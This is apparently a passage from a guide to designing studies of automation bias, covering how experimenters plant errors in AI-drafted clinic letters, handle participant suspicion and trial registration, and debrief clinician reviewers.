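Reviewers who suspect planted errors may check more carefully than they would at work. The experimenters can truthfully tell them that the letters are drafts, that some may contain mistakes, and that the study is about how people review drafts. The experimenters should not say how many mistakes there are. Omitting the warning about mistakes would be less realistic, since clinic software usually comes with some warning.

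A public trial registration can reveal a study's purpose to participants. Qazi and colleagues registered their trial under a title that began "Trust or Verify? Automation Bias", and the registry published the entry about three weeks before the planned start. A physician who looked up the trial beforehand could have learned from the summary that some recommendations would contain deliberately introduced errors. Researchers can use a neutral title and, where the registry allows it, keep details of the errors private until they have collected the data.

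After the last draft, the experimenters ask reviewers what they thought the study was about and how many errors they expected. They should not exclude everyone who guessed correctly, because finding an error gives a reviewer good reason to suspect that it was planted. Excluding suspicious reviewers would therefore remove many of those who caught errors and make wrongful acceptance look more common than it was. A better check is to analyse only each reviewer's first wrong draft, which they see before any planted error can have made them suspicious.

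The experimenters then explain the purpose, show each reviewer every error in the drafts she read, and give the correct information. Correcting the errors matters even when the patients are fictional, because a clinician could remember a false statement about a real drug. Reviewers who believed that a nurse wrote the drafts also need to learn that an AI system did. All reviewers should be able to withdraw their data, and their employers should not receive individual scores. The experimenters can ask reviewers not to discuss the errors until the study ends, but in a hospital where colleagues talk, testing everyone within a few days is safer.
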